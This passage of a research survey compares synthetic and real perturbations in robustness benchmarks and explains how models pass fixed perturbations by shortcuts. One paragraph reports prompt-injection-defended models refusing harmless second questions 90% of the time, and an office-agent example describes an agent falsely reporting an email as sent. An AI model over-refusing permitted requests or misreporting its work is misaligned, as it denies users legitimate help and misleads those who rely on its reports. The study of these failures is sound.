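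These results are good evidence that artificial blur predicts performance on real blur, but they do not support Hendrycks and colleagues' broader description of ImageNet-C as a proxy for "real-world robustness". The blur result is consistent with that of Taori and colleagues, which was about averages over many corruptions and did not rule out that a particular corruption predicts a particular real change. Taori and colleagues also found that accuracy under brightness changes and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of accuracy on newly collected datasets, but models trained on those two changes gained little on those datasets, so a correlation need not reveal a cause.

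### Snow, fog and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) examined the question for road scenes, where the real disturbances match some of ImageNet-C's more closely. It tested about 26 models that label every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All had trained on Cityscapes, a set of pictures taken in ordinary weather. The study applied the 15 corruptions to Cityscapes test images at the middle severity and compared the models' scores with those on ACDC, a set of photographs of similar scenes at night and in real rain, snow and fog.

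| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted real failures best, although it looks quite different from real snow. A perturbation therefore doesn't have to look realistic to people to be a good predictor. Artificial fog did poorly, perhaps because real fog thickens with distance and the program that adds the fog works on a flat image. Changing the brightness of daytime photographs predicted little about night driving, perhaps because it doesn't add headlights or street lamps.

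With so few models, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one, so frost's advantage over fog as a predictor of real fog could be chance. The gap between snow and fog is harder to explain by chance. The scores are also not adjusted for clean accuracy, which probably raises all the correlations. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. Given the figures for fog and darkness, a carmaker worried about either condition should not rely on that conclusion.

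A builder can also make controlled perturbations physically real. *ImageNet-ES*, a benchmark from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), varies the lighting and camera settings when the picture is taken instead of editing the file afterwards. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the benchmark uses photographs of images on a monitor, taken with the room light on or off and with 27 combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. A 2025 successor uses photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Both use pictures of objects instead of the objects themselves, but the camera produces the noise and blur.

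### Misspellings in translation

Text has a similar history, beginning with translation programs. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) misspelled words in French, German and Czech talks before machine-translating them into English. For human errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, then replaced every word for which they had a misspelling. Their artificial errors included swapping two letters in a word and replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

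They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In Czech, the artificial errors gave the wrong order:

| System | Clean | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

In Czech, the system that coped best with both types of artificial error came last on human errors. In German, the same three systems had identical rankings on keyboard typos and human misspellings, so the Czech reversal is not a general rule. Scores were lower on keyboard typos partly because the typos affected every word, while human misspellings affected only about half.

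Belinkov and Bisk's training experiment is stronger evidence that the two kinds of error are different problems. Training charCNN on German text with keyboard typos raised its score on such typos from 6.4 to 33.3, close to its score of 34.8 on clean text. Its score on human misspellings barely changed, going from 14.0 to 13.9. On a benchmark made only of keyboard typos, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

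The researchers examined about 40 of the German misspellings. Around a third spelled the word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters. Hitting the wrong key was a minor cause.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) got a better result on the same talks by changing the mixture. During training they left 60% of words alone and gave each of the others a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. When 39% of the German words had human misspellings, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the misspellings. The gain was 3.4 points when about 10% of words were misspelled, and 0.2 points when 2.4% were.

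Deletion mattered most. Removing it from the mixture lowered the score by 8.4 points, compared with 0.3 for swaps. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that people often leave letters out. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletion also matters because, like insertion, it shifts the remaining letters and so forces the network to tolerate letters in unexpected positions.

The benefit did not extend to Reddit posts, where the BLEU score rose by 0.5 points from French to English and fell by 0.5 in the other direction. Reddit posts differ from standard text mostly in their slang, new words, borrowed terms and emoticons, and less in their spelling mistakes. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports more success with artificial noise modelled on social media text. In both modalities, then, an artificial change helps with a real one when the two damage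 the input in similar ways.

### Typing, speaking and translating a question

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) compared artificial and human-made noise from three sources on the same 1,190 questions, each with its answer in a given passage. A program created the artificial typing errors by giving each word a 25% chance of a neighbouring-key typo. The human typing errors came from three people who retyped the questions without being able to see what they typed, so they could not correct it.

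For speech, a synthetic voice read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them; three people then recorded the same questions. For translation, a program turned the questions into German and back, and the human version started from professional German translations. The table gives the drop in F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, with the artificial version first in each pair:

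| Model | Clean score | Typing, artificial / human | Speech, artificial / human | Translation, artificial / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 14.2 / 3.6 | 5.6 / 14.3 | 4.0 / 5.1 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 11.6 / 2.1 | 5.1 / 12.9 | 5.3 / 4.3 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 11.0 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 17.5 | 5.6 / 4.7 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 3.0 / 10.8 | 3.5 / 2.3 |

Ravichander and colleagues note that every test ranked the four models in the same order, with RoBERTa first, and suggest that artificial noise can help in choosing a model. The clean scores already gave most of that order, but BERT matched RoBERTa on clean questions. RoBERTa did better than BERT on noisy questions, and every artificial version correctly showed this difference.

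The artificial tests were badly wrong about which problem was worst. In those tests, typing noise lowered scores by 11.1 points on average and speech noise by 5.3, so a developer relying on them would work on typing first. With human noise, typing lowered scores by 2.4 points and speech by 13.9. The artificial tests overstated the effect of typing noise because the program altered about 24% of the words, while the typists altered only 7%. They understated the effect of speech noise because a synthetic voice is unusually clear. The recogniser got 17% of the synthetic voice's words wrong, compared with 31% for the human speakers.

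Lowering the typo rate would fix part of this, but the retyped questions are an imperfect guide to the right rate. The typists were copying text, so they were unlikely to misspell words they didn't know how to spell. Ordinary users do make such mistakes, though they can also see and correct their typing errors.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make typos more realistic with a generator that follows each language's keyboard layout and places more errors in long words and towards their ends. English readers judged an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences natural, against 4.8 for random typos, although Arabic readers showed no clear preference. The 18 language models tested performed better on the keyboard-based typos than on random ones, so a benchmark of random typos would have made them look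 more fragile.

Readers' impressions are still not records of how people type. Zhao and colleagues also misspelled 10%, 40% or 70% of words, and only 10% is close to the error rate of Ravichander's typists. With 10% of words misspelled, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from a little over 50 to around 45.

*KeySense* (2026) instead generates typos from recorded errors. It logged people typing on a touchscreen with their fingers resting on the glass, and measured how far each touch landed from the intended key and which other fingers registered by accident. It then fitted a statistical model to these records and used it to generate 146,331 misspelled words. These were meant to train a typing aid, but a benchmark builder could use the same method to set both the kind and the rate of typos from data. Typos based on these records would reflect that way of typing and might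 not match the ones people make at ordinary keyboards.

### Agents

There is little evidence on whether artificial perturbations predict agents' failures in real use. Usage logs and fault reports show that the simulated events happen, but not that the agents most affected by them in a benchmark also fail most in an office. Xu and colleagues ran every model in the same software framework and left broader deployment conditions to future work. *RobustExplain* (2026) perturbs the shopping histories that a language model uses to explain product recommendations. It uses invented customers and also leaves a check against natural noise to future work.

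Benchmark results for agents may not carry over easily to real use. The most damaging kind of perturbation differed between Xu and colleagues' two task sets, and where a perturbation entered mattered more than how it changed the information. Agents might therefore rank differently in an office where users write complete requests but tools often fail than in one where tools are reliable but users are hurried.

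In a direct test, researchers would give the same agents to comparable groups of office workers and record which runs met a tool error, a missing detail or an outdated document. They would compare each agent's success on those runs with its success on undisturbed ones, then check whether, among agents with similar clean scores, a larger drop on the benchmark predicts a larger gap in real use. They would need to assign tasks to agents at random, since people may give harder work to the agents they trust. Someone would also have to judge whether each task succeeded, because real requests don't come with reference answers.

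### Using a perturbation to find a cause

Artificial changes can show why a model failed, which real data rarely does. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for speech recognition. Volunteers' recordings may combine a cheap microphone, background noise and unfamiliar pronunciation, so a poor score on them doesn't identify the problem. The benchmark includes some real recordings with few, known disturbances, but it also adds disturbances to clean speech one at a time, such as an echo or street noise at a set volume.

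NoiseQA removed the punctuation from clean questions and changed nothing else, because speech recognisers usually leave punctuation out. BERT's score fell by 5.1 points. This drop would have been a poor forecast of the total loss of 17.5 points from speech, but the test led to a simple repair. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcribed question raised BERT's score on speech by 6.5 points.

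The repair must also be tested on real cases, because a model can improve on the artificial change alone, as charCNN did after training on keyboard typos. For the office agent, a builder might make the address book time out on the first call and find that the agent reports the email as sent when it has sent nothing. This false report is worth fixing however often timeouts occur in real use, but the office needs its own logs to estimate how many budgets will fail to arrive next year.

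## How a fixed perturbation can be passed by a simple rule

If every perturbed item in a benchmark follows the same pattern, a model can learn the pattern and score well without becoming more robust. The clearest documented case is in reading comprehension, where models did badly on a test, then appeared to master it after extra training.

### A distracting sentence at the end

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, the same measure of word overlap as in NoiseQA. Let p be the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the gold answer, and r the share of the gold answer's words that the model included. Then

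F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

If the gold answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The benchmark averages F1 over all questions and reports the average out of 100.

Jia and Liang's program, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of a paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but concerns something else, so the gold answer stays correct. AddSent works in four steps:

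1. It alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with a single fixed fake answer, which in this case is "Central Park".
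3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five paid workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer. The program tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

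In the best-known example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. AddSent adds the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." One of the leading models of the time then changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence is about a different game and gives a shirt number instead of an age.

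Across sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, while people's scores fell far less. Most of these failures were real errors. Jia and Liang read 100 of one model's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer to the question.

They put the sentence last partly to keep the items valid. In the middle of a paragraph, it might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and at the start it would displace the topic sentence. Putting it last helped to preserve the meaning but also made the perturbation predictable.

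Jia and Liang then retrained one model, BiDAF, on the original training questions and copies with an added sentence, which they generated using only the three automatic steps. To find out what the model had learned, they wrote a variant called AddSentMod, which puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean".

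| Test | Original training | Training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The new training recovered 87% of the loss on AddSent but only 12% of the loss on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

The model probably learned a slightly subtler rule than always ignoring the last sentence. Some real answers are in the last sentence of an unaltered paragraph, so a model that always ignored it should have lost more than 0.7 points on the unaltered test. Perhaps the model ignored a final sentence only when it closely resembled the question or contained a familiar fake answer.

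### Separating the two rules

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a stronger model. They identified two rules that a model can learn from AddSent's sentences: the last sentence is unlikely to contain the real answer, and the names on the fixed list of fake answers are always wrong.

Their own program, AddSentDiverse, removes both patterns. It inserts the sentence at a random place and takes each fake answer from the real answers to other SQuAD questions, so a name that is wrong in one item may be right in another. Items with an added sentence made up 20% of the training data for both programs. The table gives F1 scores:

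| Training | Unaltered | Sentence at end (AddSent) | Sentence at start | Sentence at random place | Start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the added sentence to the start lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The rule about position therefore mattered much more than the rule about names. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored about the same wherever the sentence appeared.

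But the model trained on AddSent scored 2.6 points higher on AddSent itself, so a benchmark made only of AddSent items would have ranked the more fragile model first.

Wang and Bansal also compared four training positions:

| Position in training | Tested at end | Tested at start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| End | 79.5 | 52.0 |
| Middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

They predicted that a model trained with the distraction always in sixth place would cope much better with distractions at the end of a paragraph than at the start. A model can count sentences from either end, and in a paragraph of typical length the sixth sentence is close to the end. The model scored 77.7 with distractions at the end and 64.4 with them at the start. For a model trained with the distraction in third place, they predicted a slight difference, and the scores were 75.5 and 72.8. These results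 are strong evidence that the models were using position.

The model trained with AddSentDiverse may not have learned to read carefully. Every test sentence was still made by the same method, so a model could pass by learning to reject any sentence that repeats the question with a name changed. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model can improve on one test of a language feature and still fail another test of the same feature, such as one with more complex sentences.

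### The argument from predictability

Suppose the builder tests the office agent by adding a distraction to the end of every request, as in "Email the March budget to everyone on the finance list except Dana. Omar emailed the April budget to everyone on the sales list except Priya." An agent that drops the last sentence of every request passes the test. Then a real user writes, "Email the March budget to everyone on the finance list. Leave Dana out." The agent drops the last sentence and sends Dana the budget.

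Something similar has happened with models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text the model reads. In their training data, hostile text tends to come late in the prompt. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave such models two harmless questions in one prompt. One defended version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while the undefended version refused the second only 4% of the time. A rule based on position would produce this behaviour, but that cause is an inference because Li and colleagues did not retrain the models with hostile text in other places.

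The argument that a high score may reflect a rule instead of a skill has four premises:

- The perturbation follows a predictable pattern.
- The model has met the pattern before, usually in training.
- The test never departs from the pattern.
- The rule is easier to learn than the skill.

Many current benchmarks are predictable, often for good reasons. Zhou and colleagues always put the error at the agent's first tool call to keep results comparable. An agent that always repeats its first call, regardless of the error message, would pass every one of these tests in which that call was correct. Brittlebench's typos are less predictable because they fall on random words. A rule that corrects every misspelling would help, but correcting misspellings is much of what that test is meant to measure.

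One objection is that a model may never have met the pattern, and it cannot have learned a special rule for a perturbation it never trained on. None of the sixteen models in Jia and Liang's main test had trained on AddSent, and all of them did badly. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that even GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, lost 14 points of F1 when the prompt included four extra paragraphs that seemed relevant but weren't. Passing an unfamiliar kind of test is much better evidence of skill than passing after training on similar items.

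It is hard to know which perturbations a current model was trained on. Developers rarely publish all their training data, and benchmark items posted online can end up in it. Some developers also train on perturbations deliberately. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend this for agents that learn from recorded examples. One of their tests keeps a familiar tool's name but changes its description to forbid using it. Their trained agent's accuracy fell by 50.4 points on this test, but by only 4.1 points when 30% of its training examples contained perturbations.

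Keeping the test items secret does not solve this problem. Training on other questions with the same kind of addition was enough for BiDAF to pass its AddSent test, even though it had not trained on the test questions themselves. The objection is therefore strongest for a new kind of perturbation and weakens once developers know about it.

A test that always follows the same pattern can mislead, as a recent student project shows. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained a small language model on SQuAD and AddSent items. Their best version gave exactly the right answer to 89.9% of AddSent questions and 90.7% of unaltered ones, which they describe as near-parity. They cite the rise from 34.8 to 70.4 in Jia and Liang's experiment, but they did not move the added sentence, so their model may have learned the same rule as BiDAF.

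They also tried adding other kinds of distraction to the training data. The AddSent score fell from 88.4% to 86.1%, and they advised developers to prioritize model size over data diversity. Wang and Bansal's results give a reason to doubt this advice. Varied training also slightly lowered their model's AddSent score, but it raised the score by 17 to 30 points when the distracting sentence was moved, a gain that a test made only of AddSent items cannot measure.

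Whether the rule is easier to learn than the skill is hardest to judge for current models. BiDAF learned to read from SQuAD's training questions, with little prior knowledge of language, so learning to use position was far easier than learning to use meaning. A large language model may already have the skill before it trains on the task, and if it does, a rule offers it little advantage. The best evidence on whether the rule is easier to learn comes from agents and their tools.

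### Learning a tool's name instead of its meaning

Developers often train agents on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a stronger model carrying out tasks. Each tool keeps the same name throughout these records, so an agent can succeed by learning which name to write in which situation, without learning what the tool does. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* by renaming the actions in 16 simulated environments, once with synonyms and once with meaningless symbols. They kept the tasks and the effects of each action the same, and described what each action did.

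In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one of the new names for "click" was "press". The AgentLM models in the table trained on trajectories from these environments, and the GPT models serve as untrained comparisons:

| Agent and task | Original names | Renamed, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebShop | 46.0 | 56.4 and 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, WebShop | 36.2 | 34.2 and 1.3 |
| AgentLM-14B, WebShop | 61.2 | 4.4 and 3.1 |
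| GPT-3.5, database queries | 57.3 | 53.3 and 55.3 |
| AgentLM-70B, database queries | 42.0 | 2.0 and 13.3 |

AgentLM-14B appears to perform best on WebShop when the actions keep their original names. In one failed run, a trained agent kept writing "click" even after an environment message said that only "find" and "press" were valid. GPT-5-mini's performance also dropped sharply under one of the two renamings, so the change may have made some WebShop tasks harder for reasons unrelated to trajectory training.

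Training on trajectories did teach some agents more than the names of actions. On SciWorld, which simulates science experiments, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60.1 to 86.2. When the actions were renamed in two different ways, the trained model scored 67.1 and 59.5, compared with 55.3 and 50.8 for the untrained one, so between a third and a half of the improvement remained. On WebShop, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its improvement.

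Gu and colleagues also measured preference directly, by offering each action under its old name and a synonym at the same time. For task k, let oₖ be the number of times the agent used old names and sₖ the number of times it used synonyms. Over K tasks,

Interface Reliance = exp( (1/K) × Σ log( (oₖ + 1) / (sₖ + 1) ) ).

A value of 1 means no preference, and 10 means the agent used the old names roughly ten times as often. The researchers ran every task twice, listing each name first in one of the runs, to cancel out any preference for the first option. On household tasks in the ALFWorld environment, a mid-sized AgentLM model scored 15.5, while two untrained models scored 0.96 and 1.23.

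On WebShop, however, the same AgentLM model scored 1.00, even though renaming had reduced its success there to almost nothing. A preference for familiar names therefore can't fully explain the drop.

In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) reproduced the WebShop result with a smaller AgentLM model, whose score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press". After they trained it to choose the same action regardless of the arbitrary names given to the actions, it scored 76.0 with the synonyms, so the renamed task was solvable and the original training was too narrow. But even before this training, the model scored 75.7 when a translation layer replaced the names with neutral identifiers. Unfamiliar names do not always make the model fail, and the way a benchmark introduces them seems to matter.

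Another of their experiments closely resembles the AddSent case. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tool lists that each contained one added near-duplicate tool, then tested it on requests for a cheap or fast option, with two equivalent tools on the list. The model called the right tool correctly 70.8% of the time when that tool came first, but only 16.5% of the time when the worse tool came first. This gap shows that the model was relying on position. The 43.7% average alone would suggest instead that it was poor at comparing costs.

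How much an agent relies on such rules also depends on how it was trained. Lv and colleagues compared an agent that copied recorded steps with one that learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards for correct results. Both lost accuracy when tool names became misleading or random, but the copying agent lost more. Lv and colleagues argue that penalties for wrong calls force an agent to read the descriptions.

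That explanation is incomplete, because as long as the names never change in training, an agent that chooses tools by name earns the same reward as one that reads their descriptions. Tajdini and colleagues found mixed results, as this would suggest. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between accuracy on the original tools and accuracy on altered ones from 29.8 to 32.7 points for one small model, and narrowed it from 10.2 to 8.4 for another. In all of these experiments, the trained models were small or several years old. The experiments show that a modern language model can learn a simple rule instead of the intended skill, but not how often this happens in the largest models.

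### Inoculation by fine-tuning

When a model fails a perturbation, the cause may be a gap in its training data, which a few examples would fill, or a deeper weakness. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. They take a model that has trained on ordinary data, train it further on a small number of perturbed examples, and then measure its clean and perturbed scores again. (*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an unrelated method, which draws out an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less afterwards.)

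| Clean score afterwards | Perturbed score afterwards | Likely cause, according to Liu and colleagues | Perturbations with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still high | Rises to about the clean level | The original training data lacked variety | Adding "and true is true" or "and false is not true" |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a basic weakness | Spelling errors; much longer texts |
| Falls | May rise or not | The perturbed set follows a pattern that conflicts with the original data | Number problems; AddSent sentences |

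All of these perturbations except the AddSent sentences come from tests of whether one statement follows from another. Training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of one model's gap on the added phrases. The number problems were just as easy to fix, which is suspicious because a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on the number problems. About a third of these problems contained "more than" or "less than", and the correct label for 95% of those was "neutral".

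Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 examples with AddSent sentences closed more than 60% of the gap between its clean and adversarial scores, but lowered its clean score by 7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model exploited the fact that the added sentence always came last.

The method can miss a shortcut when the clean score stays high. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF lost only 0.7 points on unaltered paragraphs and recovered most of its loss on AddSent. According to the table, this pattern indicates a gap in the training data, but results on AddSentMod showed that the model had learned a rule. The clean score probably stayed high because Jia and Liang trained on a mix of perturbed and clean examples, whereas Liu and colleagues used only perturbed ones in the extra training. The same doubt applies to "and true is true", since a model could recover its lost score there by learning to ignore that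 one phrase.

If a model's score doesn't change after training on perturbed examples, the result is ambiguous, because there may have been too few examples. Belinkov and Bisk's translation system learned to handle keyboard typos almost perfectly after training on a whole dataset of them.

A benchmark builder can check for this shortcut by holding back items that break the pattern. The builder could train the office agent on a hundred requests that end in a distraction, then test it on requests with new distractions at the end, requests with distractions at the start, and requests whose last sentence matters, such as "Leave Dana out." If the agent improves on the first two sets and still leaves Dana out on the third, its earlier failures probably came from a lack of practice with distractions. If it improves only when the distraction comes last, or starts sending Dana the budget, it has learned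 to skip the last sentence.

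## How much variety a benchmark needs, and of what kind

A builder can vary perturbations within a family or across families. For the office agent, one family might be irrelevant sentences added to the request. Varying perturbations within that family means changing the sentences' position, their wording, and how strong the distraction is (one extra sentence or five). To add variety across families, the builder would also test typos, rewordings, tool errors and outdated documents.

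Variety within a family of perturbations and variety across families guard against different shortcuts. An agent that skips the last sentence of every request fails once the distracting sentence moves, which is why Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse inserts it at random places. But an agent that ignores any sentence about somebody else's email can pass wherever that sentence goes. Only a test from another family, such as an address book that times out, would show that it gives up when a tool fails.

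The number of perturbation families is a poor measure of a benchmark's variety. Swapped letters, doubled letters, missing letters and neighbouring-key errors count as four families, but one spelling corrector would repair nearly all of these errors.

A standard formula from survey sampling shows what such overlap costs. Suppose the builder wants to estimate a model's average score over all the kinds of change that matter, and samples F families with N runs in total, spread evenly. If the model's true score varies between families with a standard deviation of τ, and the result of a single run has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

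SE = √( τ²/F + s²/N ).

With τ = 10 points, s = 40 points (the value for a model that succeeds 80% of the time) and 1,200 runs, four families give a standard error of 5.1 points. Doubling the runs to 2,400 barely changes it, while using twelve families with the original 1,200 runs reduces it to 3.1 points. But if those twelve are four groups of three near-identical families, F is effectively 4 and the error is back to 5.1 points. The builder therefore needs a way to measure how different two families are.

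### Measuring the distance between two changes

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built such a measure for images in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Developers often make image classifiers more robust by training them on altered copies of the pictures, which is called augmentation. When they test on ImageNet-C, they usually leave its 15 corruptions out of the augmentations, so that the classifier is tested on corruptions it wasn't trained on.

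A small experiment suggested that this precaution is too weak. Mintun and colleagues trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using a different basic augmentation for each classifier, and tested them on motion blur. None of the augmentations was motion blur, yet classifiers trained with geometric changes such as shifts did far better than one with ordinary training. Colour changes brought no gain. The training method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and when the copies are slightly shifted, the result looks like blur.

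To measure this kind of similarity, they took a classifier with ordinary training and used its last hidden layer, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has detected in a picture. Write g(x) for that list. A change t, such as a blur, gets a list of its own, which is its average effect on a fixed sample of pictures:

f(t) = average over x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ].

Two changes count as similar if the straight-line distance between their lists is small. This distance depends on how each change alters the network's representation of the picture, so unrelated programs can produce similar changes.

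A training scheme produces many different changes, and so does a corruption. The obvious way to compare the two is to average each and take the distance between the averages, but this predicts errors badly. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over a picture, and gradually reduced the share of noise. The distance between the averages grew steadily. The error on noisy pictures, however, stayed low until the share of noise was almost zero, presumably because a network can learn from a few rare examples. They therefore used the closest example in the training scheme instead of the average one. For a sample A of training changes and a sample C of versions of the corruption, the minimal sample distance is

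d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average over c in C of f(c) ‖.

Mintun and colleagues tested the measure on all 2⁹ = 512 training schemes that can be made by including or leaving out each of nine basic changes, five geometric and four of colour. For each scheme, they used 100,000 sampled augmentations to calculate the distance to a corruption, then compared that distance with the error a classifier trained on the scheme made on that corruption. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, so schemes that came closer to a corruption generally did better on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions, and they suggest that it varies so much from picture to picture that the network's features represent it poorly.

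### Corruptions unlike the familiar ones

If robust classifiers do well on ImageNet-C because their training augmentations resemble its corruptions, their advantage should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. These include sparkles, wave patterns and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the severities so that a classifier with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They chose the ten corruptions before seeing how any augmentation method performed on them.

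| Training | Error on ImageNet-C, % | Error on ImageNet-C-bar, % | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method lost at least a third of its improvement over ordinary training. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the picture, matched AugMix and beat AutoAugment on ImageNet-C, but did worse than AutoAugment on the new corruptions.

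Five other models, whose robustness comes mainly from sources such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so the new set is not simply harder. Two did worse, by at most 1.1 points, and three did better, by 2.3 to 3.4 points.

The distance measure is sometimes wrong. It placed a new corruption, a kind of speckled noise, far from ImageNet-C, although Mintun and colleagues consider it much like impulse noise. Every augmentation method helped with this corruption. Without it and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training, so nearly all of their benefit on the new set came from two of the ten corruptions. Similarity also can't explain every loss. Training on pictures repainted in other visual styles was also less effective on the new set, although such pictures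 don't look like any of the corruptions.

These results are still good evidence that leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is not enough, because training on a similar augmentation can have much the same effect as training on the corruption itself. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. By that analogy, ImageNet-C is a test set of 15 examples, however many photographs it contains. They recommend holding back a second set of corruptions unlike the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied extra corruptions for validation, but these are too similar to the main 15 to serve as that second set.

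### The same inference in other sentences

Variety within a family raises a similar problem for text. Liu and colleagues had proposed that if a model improves after training on a few perturbed examples, its earlier failures probably came from a gap in its training data. Rozen and colleagues tested whether a model that improves this way has learned the general skill or only the kind of sentence in the examples.

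They used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on two kinds of inference. One concerns verbs such as "lend". If allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, it follows that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, but not that they have promised to lend Italy. Before any special training, the model accepted almost every conclusion, so it got 99.9% of the valid ones right but only 2.3% of the invalid ones. Training on 4,000 examples raised its score on the invalid conclusions to about 90%.

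Rozen and colleagues then changed one property of the sentences at a time. A model trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long, complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences. Verbs not seen in training made little difference.

The second kind of inference involves numbers. For example, if a marriage lasted more than seven years, it lasted more than two. Sentence complexity made little difference here, at most 3.2 points after 3,000 training examples, but the range of the numbers mattered a great deal. A model trained on numbers from 30 to 49 stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples, and showed no sign of improving further. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had memorised pairs of numbers. Because the model succeeded on number problems like those in its training, Liu and colleagues' test would have indicated a gap in the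 data, even though the model had not learned to compare numbers in general.

A benchmark builder can't know beforehand which property of a sentence a model will depend on, since the model depended on sentence structure in one case and the range of the numbers in the other. A large number of items doesn't protect against this either. The number problems included about 602,000 examples, all made from 30 sentence templates.

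### Training on three groups of faults and testing on a fourth

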